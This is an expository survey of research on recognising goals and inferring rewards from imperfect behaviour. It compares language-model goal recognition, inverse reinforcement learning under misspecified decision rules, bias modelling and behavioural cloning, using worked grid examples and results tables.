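A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people do things, so it may be able to recognise a goal without a planner or practice at the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B "zero-shot", meaning with no worked examples and no training for the task.

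Each prompt contained a formal model of the actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The language model had to give every goal a score, with all scores adding up to 1, and then explain its answer. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and operating robots at a dock.

For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The method works out each goal's landmarks in advance and chooses the goal with the largest share of its landmarks observed so far. It would not help at the start of a trip on the grid, because no single step is essential for reaching A or B. Building a tower of blocks has many more essential steps.

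The table shows how often the true goal had the highest score, including ties:

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead came partly from naming more goals. With 10% of the actions visible, it ranked an average of 4.9 goals joint first, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. With all the actions visible, it was almost as accurate as the landmark method, and on average 94% of its top-ranked goals were correct, compared with 89% for the landmark method. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions visible than with 10%.

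The explanations show that the models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o often gave reasons that contradicted its scores. GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully about missing actions but tended to settle on one goal too soon, and in one case it worked out the final stack of blocks incorrectly despite seeing every move. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing. It sometimes rejected a sequence as impossible because steps were missing, though the prompt included no warning that steps could be missing.

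Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they combine evidence rather than in what they know about the tasks. But the comparison doesn't fully separate ability from effort. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give its scores before working through the actions. Gusmão and colleagues have not yet tested the reverse order. None of the four models is among the strongest now, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

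## What happens when the observed agent is not rational?

People often err in systematic ways. They put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge how long things take, and give in to temptations they had meant to avoid. An observer who treats such mistakes as random may conclude that the person wanted the result. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, and an observer would be wrong to infer that they wanted to miss the deadline and lose sleep over it.

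### From perfect rationality to no assumption

The table lists assumptions an observer can make about an agent's decision rule, roughly from strongest to weakest. The last column shows what nine trips in ten to A would imply about the rewards under each assumption, if the agent chooses between the two destinations and each step subtracts 1 from its total reward.

| Assumption about the agent | What the observer must supply | Inferred r_A − r_B |
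|---|---|---|
| It always acts optimally | Nothing more | −2, with no explanation for the 9-to-1 split |
| It makes random errors, following the Boltzmann rule | A value for β | ln 9 / β − 2 |
| It makes random errors, following the ε-greedy rule | Nothing more | Anything above −2 |
| It has a particular bias or false belief | The form of the bias | −1.80, if β = 1 and it wrongly believes that B is six steps away |
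| It follows a rule that can be learned | Behaviour in other tasks, and some idea of the rewards or the agent's competence | Depends on those tasks |
| None (cloning) | Nothing | No estimate |

An ε-greedy agent takes the best option except with probability ε, when it picks at random. With ε = 0.2 and two options, it picks the better one 90% of the time. Its error rate is the same however large the difference in value, so an observer can infer only that the trip to A is worth more than the trip to B, not how much more. Assuming a particular bias is a weaker assumption than random error only if the observer also allows for the agent not having that bias.

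The Boltzmann rule gives an exact answer, but that answer depends heavily on β:

| β | Inferred r_A − r_B | Predicted trips to A if both places were equally far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 2 | −0.90 | 14% |

All three rows fit the ten trips perfectly, but the preferred place changes from A to B when β rises above about 1.10. If the agent valued the places equally and β were 2, it would go to A, the nearer place, 98% of the time. It went to B more often than that implies, so B must be worth more. If β were 0.5, an agent that valued the places equally would go to A only 73% of the time. It went to A more often than that, so A must be worth more. An observer who doesn't know β learns only that r_A − r_B is above −2, the same as under the ε-greedy rule.

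### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Behaviour alone is not enough to infer both an agent's decision rule and its reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A decision rule p maps a reward function R to a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a decision rule p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a rule that ignores the reward and always returns π.

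This ambiguity is worse than when the agent is known to be optimal, because the compatible rewards can now be complete opposites. Watching the agent in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the largest loss any policy could cause.

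Results like this usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs are compatible with any policy:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the decision rule returns π whatever the reward is.
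- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the agent takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, for two reasons:

1. Applying p to R gives π, so a short addition turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π.
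2. Another short addition turns a program for π into a program for any of the absurd pairs.

If the additions come to at most c symbols, then

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R).

A preference for simplicity also does little to separate a sensible pair from its opposite. Each rule p has an opposite rule −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so an agent that pursues R with some skill behaves exactly like one that has reward −R and acts against it to the same degree. On the grid, the opposite agent enjoys every step, values the two places in the reverse order, and has β = −1, so it tends to pick the trip it values less. Like the original agent, it goes to A nine times in ten. Its description needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

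### How far the argument reaches

Assuming that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly is generous, since less data would not make inference easier. But a policy covers only what an agent does, and the observer may also have evidence about how the agent reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win. If she estimates her chances from her cards and calls when she thinks she will win, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when she thinks she will lose, she wants him to win. To use this evidence, an observer has to know what each part of her reasoning stands for.

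The choice of programming language is a weaker point in the argument, because a contrived language could represent the true pair as a single symbol. The theorem therefore applies only to languages in which operations such as applying a rule to a reward or reversing a sign take few symbols. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

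The size of c also matters. If every extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. The proofs limit how much longer the absurd pairs can be than the true one, but do not show that the absurd pairs are shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, and give several arguments. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and with the order in which questions are asked. This information seems to go beyond what is in the policy, which makes the conjecture plausible.

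Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the absurd pairs. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but not others that split the complexity between the two.

The argument shows that an observer can learn what an agent wants only by assuming something about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption". People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The argument does not affect prediction or policy cloning in the environment the observer already knows, because every compatible pair gives the same policy.

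### Modelling a particular bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) supply such an assumption in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by modelling false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so they plan to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, they switch to the $100.

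A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. Suppose the agent on the grid has k = 1, earns 10 for stopping at A or 20 for stopping at B, and treats stopping as a separate action. Its discounted values are:

| Where the agent is | Value of going to A | Value of going to B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1.83 | 1.92 |
| (1,0), after one step east | 4.00 | 3.17 |

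A naive agent that sets out for B by going east changes its mind after one step and stops at A. A sophisticated agent goes north first to avoid the temptation of A, as on the tenth recorded trip. Without discounting, the trip to B would be worth 16 and the trip to A 8. An observer who assumed the agent's errors were random could therefore see nine naive trips to A and infer nearly the opposite of what the agent wants on reflection.

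Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's rewards, beliefs, discounting, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or unbiased) jointly. In one test, an agent ate at a doughnut shop on two of three trips. On the third, it took a longer route to a vegetarian café and so avoided passing a doughnut shop. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model that assumed the agent was time-consistent inferred a preference for doughnuts.

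Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations for single trips. The three most common kinds of explanation matched the three that the model rated highest, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common than temptation. An agent with a false belief might, for example, have walked past a closed noodle shop because it thought the shop was open. These experiments compare the model with human judgement, since the agents were invented and had no true preferences to check against.

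### Learning the decision rule

There are too many human biases to model one by one, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the decision rule itself. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that the agent uses the same rule in similar environments, which rules out some absurd explanations but not the opposite pair. They then tried two further assumptions:

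- The observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks. It learns the rule from those tasks, then uses the rule to infer the rewards in the others.
- The agent is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the rule and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

They tested both on 14 by 14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, an agent that could plan only a few steps ahead, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. The second and third columns show how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often the observer predicted an optimal agent's actions after the walls moved. That figure is low partly because several actions are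 often equally good.

| Observer's method | Reward earned, all agents | Reward earned, noisy version of the optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67% | 9% | 61% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Learn the rule from known rewards | 90% | 91% | 62% |
| Learn the rule, starting from optimality | 86% | 91% | 64% |
| Learn the rule with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 72% |

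The method in the last row predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. One would expect this result from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. An observer who checked only how well each method predicted actions would have chosen the worst one for inferring rewards.

Learning the rule did better on average than assuming a fixed one, but the neural network also introduced error. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an almost exact planning calculation raised the reward earned from about 87% to 98%. The exact method also earned 96% or more with four of the five biased agents that had no added noise, though it modelled none of their biases. Those agents usually still reached the best location, which was enough to identify it. With the noisy version of the optimal agent, the exact method earned only 9%. In these tests, ignoring random noise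 did far more harm than ignoring a bias. Real people may have biases that keep them from reaching the best outcome, and Shah and colleagues did not test any such biases.

### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically when assuming the wrong decision rule for the agent still leads to an acceptable reward. They assume unlimited data and consider two standards. The inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one or, under the stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

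| Assumed rule | Real rules that still give the same optimal policies | Real rules that still give the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The Boltzmann rule with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The same rule with a different weight on entropy |

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will therefore correctly identify the optimal policies for an ε-greedy agent. The observer has no such guarantee for the naive agent that turns towards A at (1,0), because that agent's most frequent action there is not the best one by its own undiscounted rewards.

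The result for β is consistent with the grid, where changing β reversed the preferred place. In the theorem, the whole reward function can rescale, including the cost of a step. On the grid, the cost of a step stays fixed at 1 while everything else rescales, which is why the preference between the places changes. The trip to A is still worth more than the trip to B under every β, by 4.39, 2.20 or 1.10. In practice, an observer who knows some rewards in absolute terms, such as a price or a travel time, also needs to know β.

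Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious, since none of the standard rules tolerates them. The 2022 paper left open whether a small error would still give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this cannot be guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking). The distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the error is.

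Potential shaping causes this. A bonus for entering A and an equal penalty for stopping there no longer cancel if the discount factor is wrong. Even an error of 0.01 matters if the bonus and penalty are large enough. If they are 1,000 each, that error adds 9.9 to the value of a trip to A.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If one trip is worth 0.01 more than the other, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, the agent takes it 49.75% of the time. The two rewards rank the trips in opposite orders, but it would take tens of thousands of observed trips to tell the rewards apart.

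These are worst cases, and restricting the possible rewards can rule them out. If only r_A and r_B are unknown and B is worth 10, changing the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 lowers the estimate of r_A only from 10.20 to 10.05. But the restriction has to be correct, and the observer cannot confirm that from behaviour alone.

### Limiting how bad the agent can be

An observer can also avoid modelling mistakes and assume only a limit on how much they cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a limit ε_k and keep every reward under which

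best possible return − demonstrator k's return ≤ ε_k.

With several demonstrators, they keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

In the grid example, let D be the value of the trip to A minus the value of the trip to B. If D is positive, the agent loses an average of 0.1D per trip by going to B once in ten trips. If D is negative, it loses an average of 0.9|D| per trip by going to A the other nine times. If the average loss can be at most 0.5, D must lie between −0.56 and 5, so r_A − r_B lies between −2.56 and 3. This range contains all three of the estimates for different values of β, so the observer no longer has to choose among them, but doesn't learn which place the agent prefers.

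The limit is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A tight enough limit excludes the opposite reward, under which the agent would be doing very badly, but not a constant reward, under which nothing the agent does is a mistake. Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by taking the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy.

Many imperfect demonstrators can together provide information that none of them has alone. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured the gap, under the inferred reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method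 assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often.

They found a similar pattern when training a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of the five demonstrators used one of five calculation tools correctly and made errors with the other four. On average, the inferred score was higher for a correct solution than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

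The method depends on the limits being right. A limit that is too tight may exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, which requires some other way of judging performance.

### Recognising the goals of poor planners

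Some behaviour looks irrational only because planning is hard. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that thinks ahead for a limited time, follows a partial plan to a promising point, and then plans again. In one of their mazes, an agent wants a blue gem but uses its only key on the nearest door, which leaves it unable to reach the gem. A method that compares complete plans cannot infer this goal, because no plan for the blue gem works any more. Their method can still infer it, because an agent that looked only a few steps ahead might well have used the key that way.

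The observer, called SIPS, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As new actions arrive, it extends the plans, gives more weight to hypotheses that match the actions, and discards those that don't. It does not need a complete policy for every goal in advance.

Tan and colleagues compared SIPS with a Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann-rational actions. They also gave a second version of the Boltzmann method the recorded paths beforehand, so that it could concentrate its calculations on the states that mattered. The table shows how often each ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions:

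| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, with paths known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Network attack | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did badly on the larger tasks mainly because its calculations had not converged. When the paths were known beforehand, the Boltzmann method did better than SIPS at this stage on every task. The accuracy figures therefore show that SIPS is practical rather than that its account of mistakes is better. SIPS used 15 to 180 times less computation per step on the three larger tasks.

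A pilot comparison with people further supports that account. Eight people judged the goals in ten maze runs, six of which included mistakes or failures. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method that knew the paths. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People and SIPS soon revised their inferences about its goal, but the Boltzmann method did not, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely random error. When five people controlled the agent, SIPS identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block task, so it also works on behaviour that its own model did not produce.

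An observer may also be unable to tell what kind of mistake an agent is making, or whether the agent is being deceptive. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, argue that the observer should then become less certain about the goal. They call one set of actions strictly less rational than another if it makes every candidate goal take more effort to reach. For example, if a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, an observer can recognise that heating the oven is a waste of effort without knowing which dish the cook has chosen.

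Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula can respond in the opposite way. Masters and Sardina prove that when wasted effort adds the same amount to every goal's cost difference, the formula becomes more confident in its leading goal. They propose replacing the likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) with exp(−βΔ), and setting β from the behaviour itself:

β = (the largest value of c(G) / c(G, O) over all goals G)², 

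where c(G) is the cost of the best plan for G and c(G, O) is the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. They allow other powers than 2, and a higher one makes confidence fall faster. If the actions fit an optimal plan for some goal, β is 1. The more effort the agent has wasted whatever its goal, the closer β gets to zero.

Suppose the agent on the grid goes east and north to (1,1), then steps south and north again, once or twice. With equal priors, the probability that its goal is B is:

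| Observed steps | Original formula, β = 1 | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| East, north | 81% | 88% |
| The same, then south and north | 87% | 71% |
| The same, then south and north twice | 88% | 62% |

In Masters and Sardina's example, an agent zigzags among three goals. The original formula gives one goal a probability of 98% and, a little later, gives another more than 99%. The adjusted formula gives the same two goals 63% and 60%. It always ranks the goals in the same order as the original, so it is no better at picking the right one, but its low confidence can serve as a warning. A security system, for instance, could call in a person when confidence drops below a set level.

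## When is modelling the goal worth more than copying the behaviour?

Inferring a reward takes more computation than cloning, and it requires an assumption about how the agent makes decisions, which may be wrong. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked in *Learning from Demonstrations* whether the extra work is worthwhile. Their theory favoured cloning, but their experiments often favoured inferring the reward.

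### Why theory seemed to favour cloning

Their bound for cloning covers an agent that acts indefinitely with a discount factor γ below 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, in the states the demonstrator visits in the long run, and let ‖R‖ be the largest absolute reward. The clone's expected return then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

2‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)².

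The proof uses the fact that, at each step along the demonstrator's path, the clone would choose differently with probability ε. No return can exceed ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) in absolute value, so a single different choice lowers the return by at most twice that. The discount weights sum to 1 / (1 − γ), and multiplying the three quantities gives the bound 2ε‖R‖ / (1 − γ)². This is the discounted counterpart of εH², and it holds for any reward function and any demonstrator, optimal or not.

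In their experiments γ was 0.99, which makes the bound 20,000ε‖R‖. Two returns can differ by at most 200‖R‖, so the bound is informative only if the clone errs less than 1% of the time.

Piot and colleagues knew of only one comparable guarantee for IRL, for the method SCIRL. SCIRL estimates the feature totals that follow each action, trains a classifier to pick out the demonstrator's action from those totals, and uses the classifier's weights as the reward weights. Its bound contains the same error term as the clone's, plus a term for errors in the estimated totals. It multiplies both terms by a factor that can be much larger than 1, so on this evidence, inferring a reward only adds errors.

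The two bounds are a limited basis for comparing the methods, because an upper bound limits how badly a method can do but doesn't show how well it usually does. The bounds also use different rewards. The clone's bound concerns the true reward, while SCIRL's limits only how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the inferred reward, and that gap would be zero if the inferred reward were zero everywhere, since every policy would then be optimal.

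More recent theory gives neither method a clear advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a standard form of maximum-causal-entropy IRL is equivalent to cloning restricted to policies that some reward under consideration would produce. The two give the same answer on any dataset if the dynamics are deterministic, but are guaranteed to agree only with unlimited data if the dynamics are random. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of IRL with n trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as in earlier results. Cloning can also achieve the 1/n rate.

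An observer can therefore gain from IRL, even in an unchanged environment, if the rewards are simpler than the policies. On the grid, a table of action probabilities has 17 free numbers once stopping counts as an action, while an observer who knows the cost of a step has to find only r_A and r_B. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* suggests learning either the reward or the policy, whichever describes the behaviour more simply. For a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, that is the reward, which carries over to new terrain. For many robot-arm tasks, learning the distribution of movements directly is easier.

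### One hundred random problems

Piot and colleagues tested cloning against SCIRL and another IRL method on 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. The learners saw a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps from an optimal demonstrator. The second IRL method also received some random behaviour for comparison. The score was the share of the demonstrator's value that the learner lost, averaged over all starting states and 100 sets of demonstrations per problem.

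They repeated the experiment with three kinds of reward. The second column of the table shows how many non-zero rewards there would be in a problem with 75 states and 8 actions:

| Kind of reward | Non-zero rewards | Better method, same dynamics | Better method, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: a random reward for every action in every state | 600 | Cloning, given enough data | Cloning |
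| Sparse: zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | At most 12 | IRL | IRL |
| State-only: a random reward for each state | 75 | IRL | IRL |

Piot and colleagues' explanation is that mistakes do little harm when rewards are dense. After a wrong action, the next state offers much the same range of rewards as any other, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Dense rewards also give IRL a great many numbers to estimate. When rewards are sparse or depend only on the state, a wrong action can lead the learner away from them, and the reward function is simpler to learn. This explanation fits the results, but Piot and colleagues did not prove it.

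The tests favoured IRL by letting it use the exact dynamics to compute the best policy for the reward it had inferred. IRL would do worse if it had to estimate the dynamics, whereas the clone did not need them.

For the last column, Piot and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem, in which each action could lead to the same states as before but with different probabilities. They scored the original demonstrator's exact policy in each variant to show what a perfect clone would achieve. With dense rewards, the old policy remained nearly optimal and cloning was still the better choice. With sparse rewards, the old policy lost much of its value, and the IRL methods overtook the perfect clone as the data increased. With state-only rewards, they overtook it with even less data. More demonstrations under the old dynamics could not have closed this gap, because the clone already copied the policy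 perfectly.

IRL can transfer worse than cloning when the dynamics change, as it did in Villin and colleagues' tests with a single set of training dynamics. They measured the largest loss, while Piot and colleagues measured the average, so an inferred reward may work well in most new environments but fail badly in a few.

The case for cloning is stronger if the environment will stay the same. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that a solution to its IRL problem is also a best-fitting clone, but the reverse need not hold. Cloning is therefore the easier way to get a policy for the original environment.

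### A wall on the grid

Suppose a wall now fills the cell at (1,0), and an agent that walks into it stays where it is. The clone still steps east from the start with probability 0.9, so on average it walks into the wall nine times before it goes north. From there it copies the one recorded trip to B, so it always ends up at B, even though the agent it was cloned from went to A nine times in ten.

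The library of seven routes also gives B as the destination. The wall blocks the only route to A and three of the six routes to B, so the three remaining routes all lead to B.

An observer who has inferred a reward can plan again. The shortest route to A now goes north, east, east and south, so A and B both cost four steps. The prediction depends on the decision rule the observer assumed when inferring the reward:

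| Assumed decision rule | Predicted trips to A |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice of destination, β = 0.5 | 77% |
| Boltzmann choice of destination, β = 1 | 55% |
| Boltzmann choice of destination, β = 2 | 14% |
| Boltzmann choice among the shortest routes, β = 1 | 71% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 90% if A is worth more, 10% if B is |

The first three rows match the earlier predictions for two equally distant places, because the wall removes A's two-step advantage, which changes the odds of going to A from 9 to 9 exp(−2β). In the fourth row, A has one shortest route and B has three. Reward inference makes transfer possible, but it requires an assumption that the observer cannot check using the original ten trips.

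A few trips with the wall in place would help a great deal. Four trips to A out of the next five would be more than 200 times as probable under β = 0.5 as under β = 2. But those trips would also give the clone examples of how to get round the wall.

### Predicting routes on real roads

Transport researchers face the same problem when a city closes a road or introduces a toll. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review work on how people choose routes and plan their days, and set out what each kind of model can support:

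| What the observer has learned | What it can support | What else the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Predicting choices close to those in the record | Enough examples of similar situations |
| A reward | Planning for new destinations or a changed network | Evidence that the reward stays the same after the change |
| Utilities on a fixed scale | Estimating the value of time, or who gains and loses | Knowledge of the available options, and no hidden causes mixed in with price or time |

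If travellers affect one another, the observer also needs a model of congestion, because neither a cloned policy nor a reward for one driver accounts for these effects. When a road closes, drivers move to other roads and slow the traffic there, which changes which route the next driver should take.

Tran and colleagues give the example of a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may dislike paying, but may also have to drop a child at school, lack a car, or not know about the road. The GPS record may have a gap, or other drivers may have congested the road. A flexible reward function can fit the trips by counting all of these causes as part of the reward, but it would then predict the wrong response to a lower toll.

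They also recommend keeping physical limits out of the reward. If an observer represents a closed road as a large penalty, the modelled driver can still take it when the benefit is large enough. The wall on the grid belongs in the dynamics for the same reason.

Tran and colleagues' review found little evidence that learned rewards transfer between road networks, and few tests against actual interventions. It cites a 2023 study by Zhao and Liang, who learned a reward from taxi trips in Shanghai and predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. This is an advantage over a policy tied to particular destinations, but it does not show that the reward would still predict routes in another city or after a change in prices.

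### Cloning one policy for each goal

An observer can also use copying to recognise goals, as GRAIL does with its separate policy for each candidate. Elhadad and colleagues compare the problems it brings together as follows:

| | What it starts from | What it produces | Usual purpose | Role in GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal recognition | Observed behaviour and candidate goals | A goal, or a probability for each goal | Recognising intentions | The task itself |
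| Imitation learning | Expert demonstrations | A policy | Learning behaviour from examples | Learns one policy per goal |
| IRL | Expert demonstrations and known dynamics | A reward, often with a policy | Recovering preferences for planning | Supplies a policy per goal, but the reward goes unused |

In the motivating example, a person might be walking to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person always takes the northern one, through a park. If they set off due east, a method that assumes only that people act efficiently cannot tell which goal they have, but an observer who has learned their habits can infer that they are going to work.

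GRAIL scores a goal g by comparing each observed action a_t with the action that the policy for g would take in the same state:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖², with the sum over the T observed steps.

The observer selects the goal with the highest score. At this stage it needs no planner and no further practice in the environment. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies: behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL and AIRL involve practice in the environment during training.

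The GRAIL experiments used a simulated 9×9 grid with up to six candidate goals and a simulated robot arm with up to four. On the grid, each goal had seven trajectories for training and three for testing. The comparison methods, GRAQL on the grid and DRACO on the arm, are trained by reinforcement learning to reach each goal efficiently.

GRAIL's clearest gain over GRAQL came with biased behaviour, in which the agent always preferred one of several equally short routes. With two goals and 20% to 40% of each trajectory visible, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F-score, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The test suited GRAIL because the agent had the same preference in training and testing.

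To produce suboptimal behaviour, Elhadad and colleagues inserted unnecessary turns before each move. The table compares this with clean, optimal behaviour when there were six candidate goals:

| Behaviour | Visible | GRAQL | GRAIL with cloning | GRAIL with GAIL | GRAIL with AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Suboptimal | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
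| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

They tested each kind of behaviour under nine such combinations of visibility and number of goals. When the behaviour was optimal, GRAQL beat the cloning version in all nine. When it was suboptimal, the cloning version won seven, tied one and lost one. Assuming efficient behaviour therefore helped when the behaviour was efficient but hurt otherwise. Each score averages only ten recognition tasks, and many of the scores vary widely, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

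GRAIL's F-score on the robot arm was up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's when the movements were noisy and only 2% of each trajectory was visible. The result for clean movements is less clear. Elhadad and colleagues say in their results that every version of GRAIL beat DRACO, but in their introduction they say that GRAIL matched DRACO or did slightly worse.

GRAIL's strengths and weaknesses both show up on the 3×3 grid. If the observer splits the ten trips by destination and trains a clone on each group, the clone for A always starts east and the clone for B always starts north. One step east is then enough to identify A, whereas the cost-difference formula gives A a probability of only 64% with equal priors. But the clone for B learned from a single trip. Half the shortest routes to B start north, so that trip may have started north by chance rather than habit.

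The wall at (1,0) makes the habit misleading. Every successful trip must now start north, including trips to A, so GRAIL would treat the first successful step as evidence for B. A planner would account for both goals requiring that step, and its estimate would return to the priors. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested GRAIL only with fixed dynamics and a known list of goals.

### Inferred rewards as a way to tell agents apart

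GRAIL copies behaviour to recognise goals, whereas Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, inferred rewards to recognise patterns of behaviour. They ran IRL separately on each agent's record, then gave the inferred rewards to an ordinary classification or clustering program. They aimed to group similar agents without listing their possible goals.

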